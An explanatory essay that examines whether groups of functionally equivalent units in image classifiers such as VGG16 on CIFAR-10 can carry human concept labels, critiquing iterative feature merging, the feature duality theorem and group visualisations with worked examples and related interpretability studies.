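# Whether the features of image classifiers match human concepts, and what pictures of feature groups show

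## What it means to say that a classifier's feature matches a human concept

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "truck" or "horse". Most classifiers are neural networks. Engineers choose the network's layout, and an automatic training procedure sets the millions of numbers that determine what it computes. To get from the picture to the scores, the network computes thousands of intermediate quantities that nobody designed or named. Researchers have long asked whether these quantities correspond to things people have words for, such as wheels, fur or stripes. If they do, a person could follow in familiar terms how a classifier reaches its answer, but otherwise the names people give these quantities will mislead.

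Some of these quantities are near-duplicates, and Chen, Zhou and Yan (2024) suggested in *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* that a set of duplicates might share a single name. To judge that suggestion, we need to know something about how a classifier works and decide what would count as a match.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). These numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit does a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces the total with zero if the total is negative. That last step goes by the name of ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". Altogether:

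activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is the bias. When a unit's activation is high, people say the unit "fires".

In a convolutional network, most units take their input from a small window of the layer below, typically three positions by three. A unit in the first layer then has 27 weights, nine for each colour. The network applies the same 27 weights at every position in the picture, so the unit produces a map of activations, which are high wherever the local pattern fits the weights. Engineers call this map a channel, and one channel counts as one unit. Each later layer takes the maps of the layer below as its input. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest of every four neighbouring values, so later units draw on larger areas of the picture. The final layer has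 one unit per class and is fully connected, which means that each unit takes input from the whole layer below. Each unit's weighted sum is the score for its class, and the class with the highest score is the network's output.

The weights start out random. The training procedure feeds in labelled pictures, measures the error in the scores, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The labels give only the class of each picture, and don't indicate that trucks have wheels or where the wheels are.

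Two designs are common in this field, VGG16 and ResNet. VGG16 is a plain stack of thirteen convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers. In the standard version, the convolutional layers have 4,224 units in total, 512 of them in the last layer. ResNet, a family that includes ResNet18 and ResNet50, adds skip connections. Each block of layers computes a correction, which the network adds to the block's input. This makes very deep networks easier to train. Many networks also use batch normalisation, which subtracts an average from each unit's weighted sum and divides the result by a typical spread, both measured over a batch of training pictures. It then applies a scale and a shift learned in training, so a unit's weights alone do not determine how strongly it fires.

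Two collections of pictures matter as much as the network designs. CIFAR-10, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). ImageNet is far harder. Its usual version has 1,000 classes and more than a million photographs, which networks commonly take as inputs of 224 by 224 pixels. Chen and colleagues trained a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 that classified 93.51% of the test images correctly. For ImageNet, they used two pretrained copies of ResNet50, with accuracies of 76.13% and 80.86%.

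On the usual account, which *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, 2025) repeats, a classifier's early layers detect points and edges, its middle layers contours and textures, and its late layers objects and scenes. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced an example of this in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier from Google. One unit in its middle-to-late layers fires on cars because its weights favour car windows in the upper part of its input area and wheels in the lower part. A classifier could therefore plausibly contain something like a wheel detector.

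### The claim and its parts

Chen and colleagues use "feature" for what others call a unit or neuron, though the term can also mean any property of the input that the network computes, whether with one unit or several. They looked for units in the same layer that can replace one another with little or no effect on the output, a relation they formally define as functional equivalence. For a few groups of such units in VGG16, they made pictures of the pixels that drove the whole group, and these highlighted parts of trucks and the legs of animals. They took this to show "the possibility to align semantics to a group of equivalent features".

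Set out as an argument, the claim has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The units in the group do the same job in the network.
2. A picture made for the whole group marks the same object part in several images.
3. Therefore people can give the group a semantic label, namely the word for that part.

Premise 1 gives a reason to extend a label to the whole group once the label is justified for one member. But premise 1 would still be true if the interchangeable units all responded to some slant of grey that no language has a word for, so the label itself has to come from premise 2. Inferring a label from "several images" also requires assuming that those images are a fair sample of everything that makes the group fire.

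The conclusion is also modest, since it claims only a "possibility", which holds if even one group deserves a label. It would be more useful to know how many groups deserve one and how closely the labels fit, but that requires a definition of "align", which Chen and colleagues do not give.

### Four strengths of alignment

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) describes a concept as sorting things into those it applies to and those it does not. Having the concept also affects which tasks one can do. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. Part of a model represents the concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if removing or altering that part eliminates or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

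That account combines several requirements that are easier to judge separately. Suppose a researcher finds eight interchangeable units in a middle layer of a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 and proposes to call them the "wheel" group.

At a minimum, a feature group that matches the concept of a wheel should fire when a wheel is present. To check this, someone has to mark the wheels in the test images and decide whether to count cases such as an airplane's landing gear or a tyre half out of the frame. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 images show a wheel and the group fires on 1,800 of those, or 90%. That score isn't enough to establish a match, because a group that fired on every image would score 100%.

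To match the concept of a wheel, the group must also fire only when a wheel is present. If it fires on 3,600 images and 1,800 of them have no wheel, those 1,800 might show portholes or dark patches under a vehicle. This is hard to check on CIFAR-10 because most of its pictures of trucks and cars include wheels. A group that responds to road vehicles as a whole would look much like a wheel group until someone tested it on wheels without vehicles and vehicles without wheels.

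Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a toy example to show why neither demand is enough alone. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit fires on the first three. The table gives the scores of four candidate labels. The last column is intersection over union, which is the number of images where the unit fires and the label applies, divided by the number where the unit fires, the label applies, or both.

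| Label | Fires when the label applies | Label applies when it fires | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Labels that are too narrow get perfect scores in the first column, and the label that is too broad gets a perfect score in the second. "Pet" stands out only on the combined measure. Engineers who build detectors call the first column recall and the second precision. Oikarinen and colleagues swap these terms because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. The imaginary wheel group would score 1,800 out of 3,800, or 47%, on the combined measure.

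A very common check is to show people the images that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the label fits. For a unit labeled "wheel", this check misses any wheels that leave the unit inactive. A stricter criterion, which *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes as common in practice, is that a unit represents a concept if its activation can successfully classify that concept. This criterion accounts for the missed wheels, but it still concerns only which inputs activate the unit.

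Whether the classifier uses the group as evidence of wheels is a separate question. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several disciplines talk about representation, distinguishes states that merely carry information from states that have a causal role in what the system does. A state can hold relevant information in an easily readable form and still have no effect on behaviour. One could test the wheel group by setting all eight units to zero and observing the scores. If the classifier uses the group this way, the truck and automobile scores should fall, and by more than after zeroing eight other units from the same layer. The test needs to zero all eight because, if the units are true duplicates, silencing one removes only an eighth of what the group passes on.

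Even if removing the group lowers the truck score, that doesn't prove the group detects wheels, since it could be detecting something else in images of trucks, such as the tarmac beneath them. If it does detect wheels, removing it should lower the score mainly in images where wheels are visible. And because cars and trucks both have wheels, the group should help the classifier tell either one from a horse, but do little to help it tell a car from a truck.

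For a label to be more than one researcher's impression, people who have not heard it should arrive at it independently. Shown what the wheel group responds to, they should write "wheel" or "tyre", not "circle" or "bottom of a car". Agreeing with a suggested label is easier than coming up with it. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) asked eight people whether ready-made labels suited four sets of images, and the answer was yes 97% of the time. That result doesn't show how many of them would have chosen those words themselves.

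People may all say "wheel" about a group of features even though its activity never affects the classifier's scores. They may also have no word for a group that affects the scores a great deal. Evidence that people agree on a concept therefore cannot replace evidence that the classifier uses the group, or the reverse.

### Why anyone looks at groups

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things. This makes it hard to label units one by one, a simpler approach that much early work tried. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle property common to all three. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) addresses the same problem. According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), its examples from a late layer of ResNet50 include a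 unit for lipstick and wild boars and another for hedge mazes and toy terriers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines polysemantic units more strictly, requiring that interventions on the unit also change behaviour connected with both concepts.

O'Mahony and colleagues found some mixing of concepts in most of the units they analysed in a late layer of Inception V3, a successor of InceptionV1. Mixing also seems to increase with depth. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) compares two successive stages of a network and reports that the median unit in the deeper stage was more polysemantic than three quarters of the units in the earlier one. Car wheels are among the things that the most polysemantic units in the deeper stage respond to, so a unit that responds only to wheels may be hard to find there.

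Conversely, one concept is often spread over several units. In InceptionV1, the car unit with the legible weights feeds into a layer that has no car unit, and Olah and colleagues found the car information there spread over several units that mainly respond to dogs. They call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network represent more features than it has units. But a shortage of units cannot be the only cause of polysemantic units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites work showing that random starting weights can place several features on the same unit even when the layer has enough units for each feature to have its own, and that training can leave them there.

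*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) hypothesizes that if one unit is an unreliable sign of a concept and several units capture the same visual pattern, the network may work with groups of units, and people should try to name the groups. Whether this helps also depends on the kind of group. If a unit fires on both cats and cars, so do its duplicates. Grouping them brings together a concept that was spread over several copies, but the group still fires on both cats and cars.

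There are at least four ways to group features. One is to collect near-copies. Chen and colleagues do this with iterative feature merging, which repeatedly merges the two units in a layer whose incoming and outgoing weights are most alike. Another is to take different units that fire together and study the images that strongly activate all of them. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, 2023) combines this approach with automatic captions.

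A third kind of group is a family of units that detect variants of one pattern. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe ten units in InceptionV1 that each detect a curve at a different angle. Swapping two of these units amounts to rotating the picture, so they are not interchangeable. "Curve" describes the family as a whole, but a description of any one unit must also include its angle.

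The last way looks for learned subspaces instead of using whole units as building blocks. These subspaces are directions, or sets of directions, that combine many units in fixed proportions. O'Mahony and colleagues split a unit that fired on both apples and sports into two such directions, one for apples and one for sports. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, treated as features the fifty directions along which the activations in the last hidden layer of a ResNet18 vary most, whether or not anyone could say what each direction stood for.

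## What functional equivalence implies about meaning

The groups whose pictures show wheels and legs consist of units that are near-copies of one another. Chen and colleagues formally define what it means for such units to do the same job. Their definition starts by comparing two whole networks, so applying it to a group of units inside one network takes a few steps.

### The definition

Take two networks, A and B, with the same layout but different weights. For a given picture, let bₖ be the list of activations in layer k of B, and let Aₖ₊₁ stand for the calculation that the next layer of A performs. The features of the two networks are functionally equivalent if there is an invertible linear map Tₖ for every layer such that, for every picture in the dataset,

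Tₖ₊₁(bₖ₊₁) = Aₖ₊₁(Tₖ(bₖ))

A linear map replaces each number in a list with a weighted sum of all the numbers in it. It is invertible if another such map recovers the original list. The left side of the equation is B's next layer, translated by the map. The right side is the layer A computes from the translation of B's current layer. If the two sides are always equal, one can switch from B to A at any layer, and A's later layers will match the translations of B's.

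This is much stricter than giving the same answers. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026) gives the example of convolutional networks and vision transformers, which have very different layouts and reach similar results through different mechanisms.

The restriction to linear maps matters because an earlier version of the paper by Chen and colleagues allowed any invertible map. Under that definition, almost any two networks with the same layout would count as functionally equivalent on a finite set of pictures. As long as no two pictures produce the same activations within a network, a map can match each picture's activations in one network to its activations in the other.

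Chen and colleagues also state the definition in terms of category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. The layout of the network becomes a category, with the shapes of the activation lists as objects and the types of layer as arrows. A set of parameters becomes a functor, a structure-preserving mapping that turns each type of layer into a particular layer with its weights filled in. An equivalence is then a natural isomorphism between two functors, that is, the family of maps Tₖ satisfying the consistency condition above. This definition uses shapes, layers and weights, without reference to what the pictures show.

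### Units with identical outputs

To find redundancy within one network, Chen and colleagues compare the network with itself. Maps that leave every activation in place always satisfy the equation, so they ask when other maps do too. They then assume that each map is a permutation, which only reorders the units of a layer. By their "feature duality" theorem, a network has more than one such family of maps to itself if and only if some layer contains two different units with identical outputs.

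If the picture itself stays fixed, a reordering of the first layer must leave that layer's list of activations unchanged for every picture, and the same follows for each later layer. The reordering can therefore only exchange units with equal outputs. Conversely, one can always swap two units whose outputs are equal.

The theorem needs the picture to stay fixed, a condition Chen and colleagues do not state. For example, a network's weights might treat left and right alike, with one unit for curves that open to the left and another for curves that open to the right. Mirroring the picture and swapping the two units then satisfies the equation, even though the units' outputs differ on most pictures.

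The restriction to permutations also matters. Suppose one unit's output always equals the sum of two others'. An engineer could delete that unit and adjust the next layer's weights without changing the network's output, although no two units in the layer are alike. General linear maps would capture this redundancy, but the theorem covers only duplicates. Chen and colleagues therefore define a layer's "feature complexity" as the number of units that remain when duplicates count once. A layer of five units with two distinct outputs has a complexity of two.

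The earlier version of the paper says that exact equivalence "can hardly exist in practice". The groups in trained networks are mostly approximate, and their number depends heavily on the dataset.

### Linear mode connectivity and the gap in the proof

Chen and colleagues think simple maps between different networks are unlikely to exist, but they propose one source of examples. Two trained networks, A and B, have linear mode connectivity if blending their weights in any proportion, say 30% of A and 70% of B, gives a network with nearly the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. According to their proposition, if A has linear mode connectivity with a reordered copy of B, the features of A and B are functionally equivalent.

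The proof in the appendix starts from a different assumption, layerwise linear feature connectivity, meaning that in every layer the activations of the blended network equal the same blend of A's and B's activations. Its first equation expresses this property. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* and describe it as strictly stronger than linear mode connectivity. They prove that it implies linear mode connectivity: if each network misclassifies at most a share ε of the pictures, any blend misclassifies at most 2ε. They support the converse only with experiments, in which, whenever two networks had linear mode connectivity, they also had the layerwise property in nearly all layers, up to a scaling factor. The appendix proof therefore doesn't establish the proposition as stated.

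A later step fails even if one grants the stronger assumption. Let W_A and W_B be the weights of one layer in the two networks, and let a and b be the activations that the layer receives in each. The proof correctly reaches

(W_A − W_B)(a − b) = 0

and then concludes that W_A b = W_B b, so that A's layer would treat B's activations exactly as B's own layer does. But in the first layer both networks receive the same picture, so a − b is zero and the equation holds for any weights at all. If the picture is the single number 1 and the weights are 2 and 3, every blend of the two layers behaves just as the layerwise property requires, and still 2 × 1 is not 3 × 1. If the step were valid from the first layer onwards, the two networks would have identical activations throughout. Zhou and colleagues measured the activations of connected networks and found clear differences.

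The conclusion may still be roughly right. Zhou and colleagues also report that, when two networks have the layerwise property, researchers can join the early layers of one to the later layers of the other without training a layer to translate between them.

Little of the claim about semantic labels depends on this. The wheel and leg groups are inside a single VGG16, so feature duality is the relevant result. Zhou and colleagues excluded VGG networks from their reordering experiments because those networks did not achieve linear mode connectivity, and the ResNet-20 they used instead was 32 times its normal width.

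### Merging two copies

Iterative feature merging replaces two units with one by adding up their incoming weights and averaging their outgoing weights. Suppose two units each have incoming weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 1, and each feeds a unit in the next layer with a weight of 0.5. For inputs of 3 and 1:

- Before merging, each unit's activation is max(0, 2×3 − 1×1 + 1) = 6, and the pair contributes 0.5×6 + 0.5×6 = 6.
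- After merging, the activation is max(0, 4×3 − 2×1 + 2) = 12, and the single unit contributes 0.5×12 = 6.

This works for every input because doubling a positive weighted sum doubles the activation, and doubling a negative one leaves the activation at zero. The bias has to double too, although the published equations mention only the weights. The outgoing weights don't need to be equal. With 0.2 and 0.8, the pair would still contribute 6, and the average would still be 0.5.

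The incoming weights matter more. If an input gives one unit a weighted sum of 3 and the other −1, their separate activations are 3 and 0, but the merged unit's activation is only 2.

Batch normalisation breaks the identity even for exact copies, because it acts between the weighted sum and the ReLU. Suppose the weighted sums of each unit have an average of 2 and a spread of 2 over the training pictures, and the learned scale and shift are 1 and 0. With the weighted sum of 6 from the example above and outgoing weights of 0.5, the results are:

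| | Weighted sum | After normalisation | Contribution to next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate units | 6 each | 2 each | 2 |
| Merged unit, old average and spread | 12 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Merged unit, newly measured average and spread | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Same, with scale and shift doubled | 12 | 4 | 2 |

Only the last version preserves the output. Another problem is that Chen and colleagues ignore normalisation layers when they compare weights. Two units with identical weights therefore count as copies even if their learned shifts differ so much that one fires on pictures where the other does not.

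### What a picture of the whole group adds

Chen and colleagues made their pictures with guided backpropagation, a method that sends a signal from chosen units back to the pixels and discards negative values at each ReLU. To picture a group of units, they set the signal of every unit outside the group to zero.

If the group consists of eight exact copies, each copy sends the same signal back through the same weights, so their sum is eight times a single copy's signal. Discarding negative values preserves this factor of eight, since max(0, 8s) = 8 × max(0, s). The group's picture is therefore the picture of one member with every pixel value multiplied by eight, and the two look identical once they are rescaled for display.

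A picture of a group of units that are exact copies of each other provides no more evidence for a label than a picture of one of them. If a unit's response to three photographs of trucks is weak evidence for the label "wheel", seven duplicates of the unit don't make that evidence stronger.

Near-copies can disagree, and the disagreement may concern exactly what the label is supposed to capture. Suppose a layer receives one input h that measures wheels and another input f that measures fur, and two units compute

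unit 1 = max(0, 10h + f)
unit 2 = max(0, 10h − f)

The two units' weights point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (the maximum is 1). On a truck with h = 1 and f = 0, both activations are 10. On a cat with h = 0 and f = 3, the first unit's activation is 3 and the second's is 0. "Wheel" describes the second unit well, but the first also fires on cats. A group picture made from photographs of trucks would show wheels but not this difference.

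Merging the two units cancels the response to fur. If the classifier stays accurate afterwards, that response rarely decided the class, but the first unit did respond to fur before the merge, and its label has to account for that. On a test set of 10,000 images, a difference that changes the predicted class of 50 lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Units in the same group may therefore need different labels even when merging them lowers accuracy only slightly.

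Two units can have equal activations on every image in a finite test set and still have gradients that highlight different pixels, because a gradient depends on how the activation would change if the pixels changed slightly.

Near-copies are slightly more useful as evidence than exact copies because they differ from one another. If eight units with somewhat different weights each highlight the wheel, the highlighting is less likely to be a quirk of one unit. Checking this requires a separate picture for each unit, because a few strong units can obscure the rest in a combined picture.

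### From the same job to a meaning

The merging identity also works in reverse. Adding a second unit with the same incoming weights and bias as any existing unit, and splitting the outgoing weights between them, creates an equivalent group without changing what the network computes. This works for a wheel detector and also for a unit that *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes, which responds most strongly to a hybrid image of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Two units that never fire are also equivalent, because both outputs are always zero. Since any unit could have a duplicate whatever it responds to, having one does not show that a unit corresponds to a concept.

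In a trained network the copies arise from training, so whether a feature has copies could still be statistically linked to whether people can name it. If training duplicated nameable features more often than nameless ones, features found in groups would be more likely to be nameable. One could test this by having people try to label units without knowing which ones have copies, then comparing the success rates for units with and without copies. Chen and colleagues do not make this comparison.

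There is nevertheless a good case for naming groups rather than single units. A label that fits one unit also fits its exact copies. If an engineer deletes one copy, the group's label still applies to the rest, whereas a label for that unit alone would no longer apply to anything, even though the network works as well as before. One might also hold that a unit's meaning is its role in the network, in which case units with the same role have the same meaning by definition. This still leaves open what the meaning is and whether any human word expresses it.

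Redundancy might also mark features that the classifier relies on, since several copies can send a stronger combined signal and damage to one does little harm, but it can equally well reflect spare capacity. Two results from Chen and colleagues suggest that duplicates are at least partly surplus. They could merge more units in larger networks, and the more accurate of their two ResNet50s lost accuracy faster under merging, which they took to mean that it had learned more diverse features.

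### Why individual units should carry the labels

If invertible linear maps preserve what a network computes, a layer has many equally valid descriptions, and the list of its units is only one of them. Suppose a layer has a wheel unit with activation w and a fur unit with activation f. The layer could instead be described by w + f and w − f. The next layer could recover w as half their sum and f as half their difference, so every class score would stay the same. But w + f is high for wheels and for fur, and w − f is high for wheels without fur. Attaching the labels to w and f therefore needs a justification other than the network's output.

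Early evidence suggested that individual units are no more meaningful than random combinations of units. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared individual units with random directions, which are weighted sums of all the units in a layer with randomly chosen weights. For each unit and each direction, they found the held-out images that produced the highest values. They used a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a unit. On the digits, for example, they described one unit as sensitive to a "lower round stroke" and one random direction as sensitive to a "lower left loop". They concluded that the information about meaning lies in "the space, rather than the individual units".

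Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and looked only at the strongest responses, so they could easily have missed a difference. Instead of judging by eye, *Network Dissection* (2017) counted the distinct concepts that matched at least one of the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Rotating the layer's activations turns each unit into a mixture of many, but the network's output stays the same if the later layers undo the rotation. The number of matched concepts still fell as the rotation increased.

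This result favours the units over random directions, but it also weakens the inference from function to meaning. The original and rotated layers are functionally equivalent, yet fewer labels fit the rotated one. *Network Dissection* concludes that interpretability is "neither an inevitable result of discriminative power" nor a requirement for it.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, offer a reason why units might be special. They show that an invertible linear map applied before a ReLU can be matched by another applied after it only if the first map just reorders the units and multiplies each by a positive number. Maps that mix units fail. For example, two units might have weighted sums (1, −1) on one input and (1, −3) on another. ReLU turns both pairs into (1, 0). Replacing each pair with its difference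 and sum before the ReLU gives (2, 0) and (4, −2), which ReLU turns into (2, 0) and (4, 0). No map applied after the ReLU could turn (1, 0) into both of these. ReLU acts on each unit separately, which distinguishes the units from all other directions.

If this explains why labels fit units, the advantage should disappear where there is no ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test on three ImageNet networks. In an ordinary ResNet50, the share of units that matched a concept fell with rotation. It did not fall in a ResNet50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that also has no activation function there. Even before rotation, both of these networks had far fewer units that matched a concept. VGG16 applies a ReLU after every convolutional layer, so Chen and colleagues had some reason to work with its units.

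In the same study, Godfrey and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and joined the early layers of one to the late layers of the other. The joined network was almost as accurate as the originals when the connecting layer could mix units freely. When the layer could only reorder and rescale units, accuracy fell noticeably more, though by less than ten percentage points at all but one layer. Some of what the two networks had in common therefore lay in combinations of units, which matching units one by one would miss.

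Comparing units with random directions is also a weak test, because a method that searches for meaningful directions might do better than the units. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that such searches often find combinations that encode a single feature. However, increasing the activations along a direction can switch later units on or off, so the same direction may have different effects at different strengths. *Neural Networks and Denotation* (2021) reports that the activations of convolutional networks can also capture a property in a way that no linear combination expresses.

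Collecting copies of a unit does not help to choose between units and directions. Exact copies always have equal activations, so a group of them amounts to a single direction that weights each member equally. If the members mix two concepts, separating those concepts would require combining that direction with units outside the group.

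## Searches for equivalent groups in trained networks

The least computationally demanding way to look for copies in a trained network is to compare the weights of its units, which requires no images. Srinivas and Babu (2015) introduced this approach for fully connected layers in *Data-free Parameter Pruning for Deep Neural Networks*. For each pair of units, they multiplied the squared difference between the incoming weights by the squared outgoing weight of the unit they might remove. They deleted the unit with the lowest product and added its outgoing weights to its partner's. In a small network for handwritten digits, they removed 420 of the 500 units in one layer, and accuracy fell only from 99.06% to 98.35%.

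The product can be low because the two units are near-copies, or because the unit considered for removal has almost no effect on the next layer, however different it is from its partner. The search that produced the wheel and leg groups does not distinguish between these cases either.

### How iterative feature merging works

Chen and colleagues apply iterative feature merging (IFM) to one layer at a time. They measure the distance between units m and n as

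D(m, n) = ‖in(m) − in(n)‖² + ‖out(m) − out(n)‖²

where in(m) and out(m) are the lists of unit m's incoming and outgoing weights, and ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Compute D for every pair of units in the layer.
2. Stop if the smallest distance is more than β times the largest, where β is a threshold that the user sets.
3. Otherwise, merge the closest pair. If a unit is itself the result of earlier merges, it counts once for each original unit it contains when the algorithm averages the outgoing weights.

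Although the search itself uses no images, Chen and colleagues used test images to choose β. They tried ten values between 0.01 and 0.2 and checked the accuracy with each. In one comparison they kept the largest β that preserved 95% of the original accuracy, which would allow their VGG16's accuracy to fall to about 88.8%.

Because D adds up raw differences, it is small for any two units whose weights are all small. Two weak units that respond to different inputs can therefore have as low a D as two strong units with similar weights. The last column of the table shows D divided by the average squared length of the two units' weight lists. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) uses the same correction. The result is 0 for identical units and about 2 for unrelated ones.

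| Pair | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | D | Normalised distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | (3, 4) and (3, 5) | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | 0.03 |
| Weak | (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) | (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) | 0.0004 | 2 |

The largest distance in this layer is about 36, so β = 0.01 gives a threshold of 0.36. At this threshold, IFM merges the weak pair, whose members have nothing in common. It does not merge the strong pair until β reaches about 0.03.

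Adding up the incoming weights creates a further problem. If three identical units each have incoming weights (3, 4), merging two of them produces a unit with incoming weights (6, 8). Its distance from the third unit is 25, even though the third unit does the same job. Units with weights near zero don't have this problem, because their sums stay near zero. If the algorithm runs as published, it will find large groups of weak units more easily than large groups of strong ones.

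Srinivas and Babu had dealt with part of this by rescaling units' incoming weights to a common length before comparing them. They pointed out that, with ReLU, a unit whose incoming weights are 0.9 times another's computes the same feature.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues reduced VGG16 to 23.03% of its parameters without retraining it, and its accuracy fell from 93.51% to 91.78%. The number of distinct units rose over the first few layers, peaked in the middle and fell towards the end. If every layer had shrunk by the same share, the network would have kept about 48% of its units, because the number of weights between two layers is proportional to the product of their unit counts.

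For a more direct test, they swapped matched units within each layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. A complete swap never changes a network's output, so they measured accuracy on blends of the original and swapped networks. Halfway between the two, both units in a swapped pair have the average of their two sets of weights, which should lower accuracy if the units have different functions. Accuracy barely changed across the blends for matched units, but it dropped when they swapped the same number of units at random.

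This control matches the number of units but not the size of their weights. Averaging two units with weights near zero also does no harm, whatever they respond to. A fairer control would use random pairs with weights as small as those of the matched pairs.

On ImageNet, merging removed only about 5% of the parameters of VGG networks and about 10% of those of ResNet50, though Chen and colleagues merged units only in the last two blocks of the ResNets. They attribute the difference from CIFAR-10 to the harder task, for which networks learn more complex features. If the cut is spread evenly, removing 5% of the parameters means removing about one unit in forty. Most units in a classifier with 1,000 classes therefore have no near-copy that this method can find, so labeling only equivalent groups would leave most of the network unlabeled. The many duplicates in VGG16 may be typical of large networks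 trained on easy tasks rather than of image classifiers in general.

### Shared features and shared silence

In the last convolutional layer of the CIFAR-10 VGG16, the smallest distance between two units was 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. This is surprisingly close, given that Chen and colleagues had doubted that exact copies exist in practice. Each unit has 4,608 incoming weights and ten outgoing ones, so the typical difference per weight is less than a billionth. A simpler explanation than two active copies is that all the weights of both units are close to zero. Active units this close together would be identical up to rounding, because the usual 32-bit format stores weights of around 0.01 in steps of about a billionth.

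Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found many dead units in networks with batch normalisation and ReLU. They traced these to weight decay and L2 regularisation, which shrink every weight slightly at each training step. A unit that fires on only a few images gets few corrections, but its weights keep shrinking, so it may eventually stop firing. They counted a unit as inactive if its activation never exceeded 10⁻¹² on any training image. A second test checked whether its learned batch-normalisation scale was below 0.001. Setting such units to zero did not affect the test error.

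The table gives the share of convolutional units that were inactive by the second test. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, and Adam is a variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

| Network | Images | Training | L2 strength | Inactive units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | SGD | 0.0001 | 0% |
| Seven convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | SGD | 0.0005 | 9% |
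| Seven convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | SGD | 0.001 | 27% |
| Seven convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | Adam | 0.0001 | 70% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | Adam | 0.0001 | 83–86% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | Adam | 0.0001 | 7% |

In the last convolutional layer of the CIFAR-10 VGG16, 99% of the units were inactive. Inactive units were also more common in wider networks. This pattern resembles the IFM results, which showed a great deal of redundancy on CIFAR-10, little on ImageNet, and more in large networks and late layers. Some of the equivalence that IFM finds could therefore come from units that are all inactive.

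There are reasons for doubt, though. Chen and colleagues trained with SGD and a weight decay of 0.0001, and at that setting Mehta and colleagues found no inactive units in their seven-layer network. That network had less than half as many convolutional units as VGG16, so the result may not carry over. But weight decay is also slow at this setting. With batches of 128 images, a common size, it would shrink the weights of a unit that gets no other corrections by a factor of only about 27 over the training run. That is far too little to bring two unrelated units within 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of each other, so something else probably made them so similar.

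Chen, Kunin and colleagues describe a possible cause. SGD estimates the error from small random batches, which makes its updates noisy. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates and stay identical, and a unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero. Under certain conditions, the noise draws units towards these states. Using the normalised distance, they found several large clusters of units with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights in a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. Weak units with unrelated weights could not have produced these clusters, since their normalised distances would be about 2.

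This is the best evidence that real copies form in a VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Unlike the network with the wheel group, however, theirs had no batch normalisation, used a smoother activation function than ReLU, and had five times the weight decay. To count distinct units, they first discarded "vanishing" ones, whose weights were below 10% of the layer's maximum, and then treated units within 10% of each other as identical. IFM does not discard vanishing units.

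To find out whether the members of a group share a feature or simply never fire, one can first record each member's largest activation over the training images. Members with small weights may still fire, because batch normalisation can amplify those weights. One can then drop the members that never fire and check whether the activations of the rest rise and fall together from image to image. Finally, one can compare merging the group with deleting it. If no member ever fires, neither changes the classifier's scores. If the members share a feature that the classifier uses, merging them leaves the scores nearly unchanged, but deleting them all changes the scores noticeably. Chen and colleagues report only the effect of merging.

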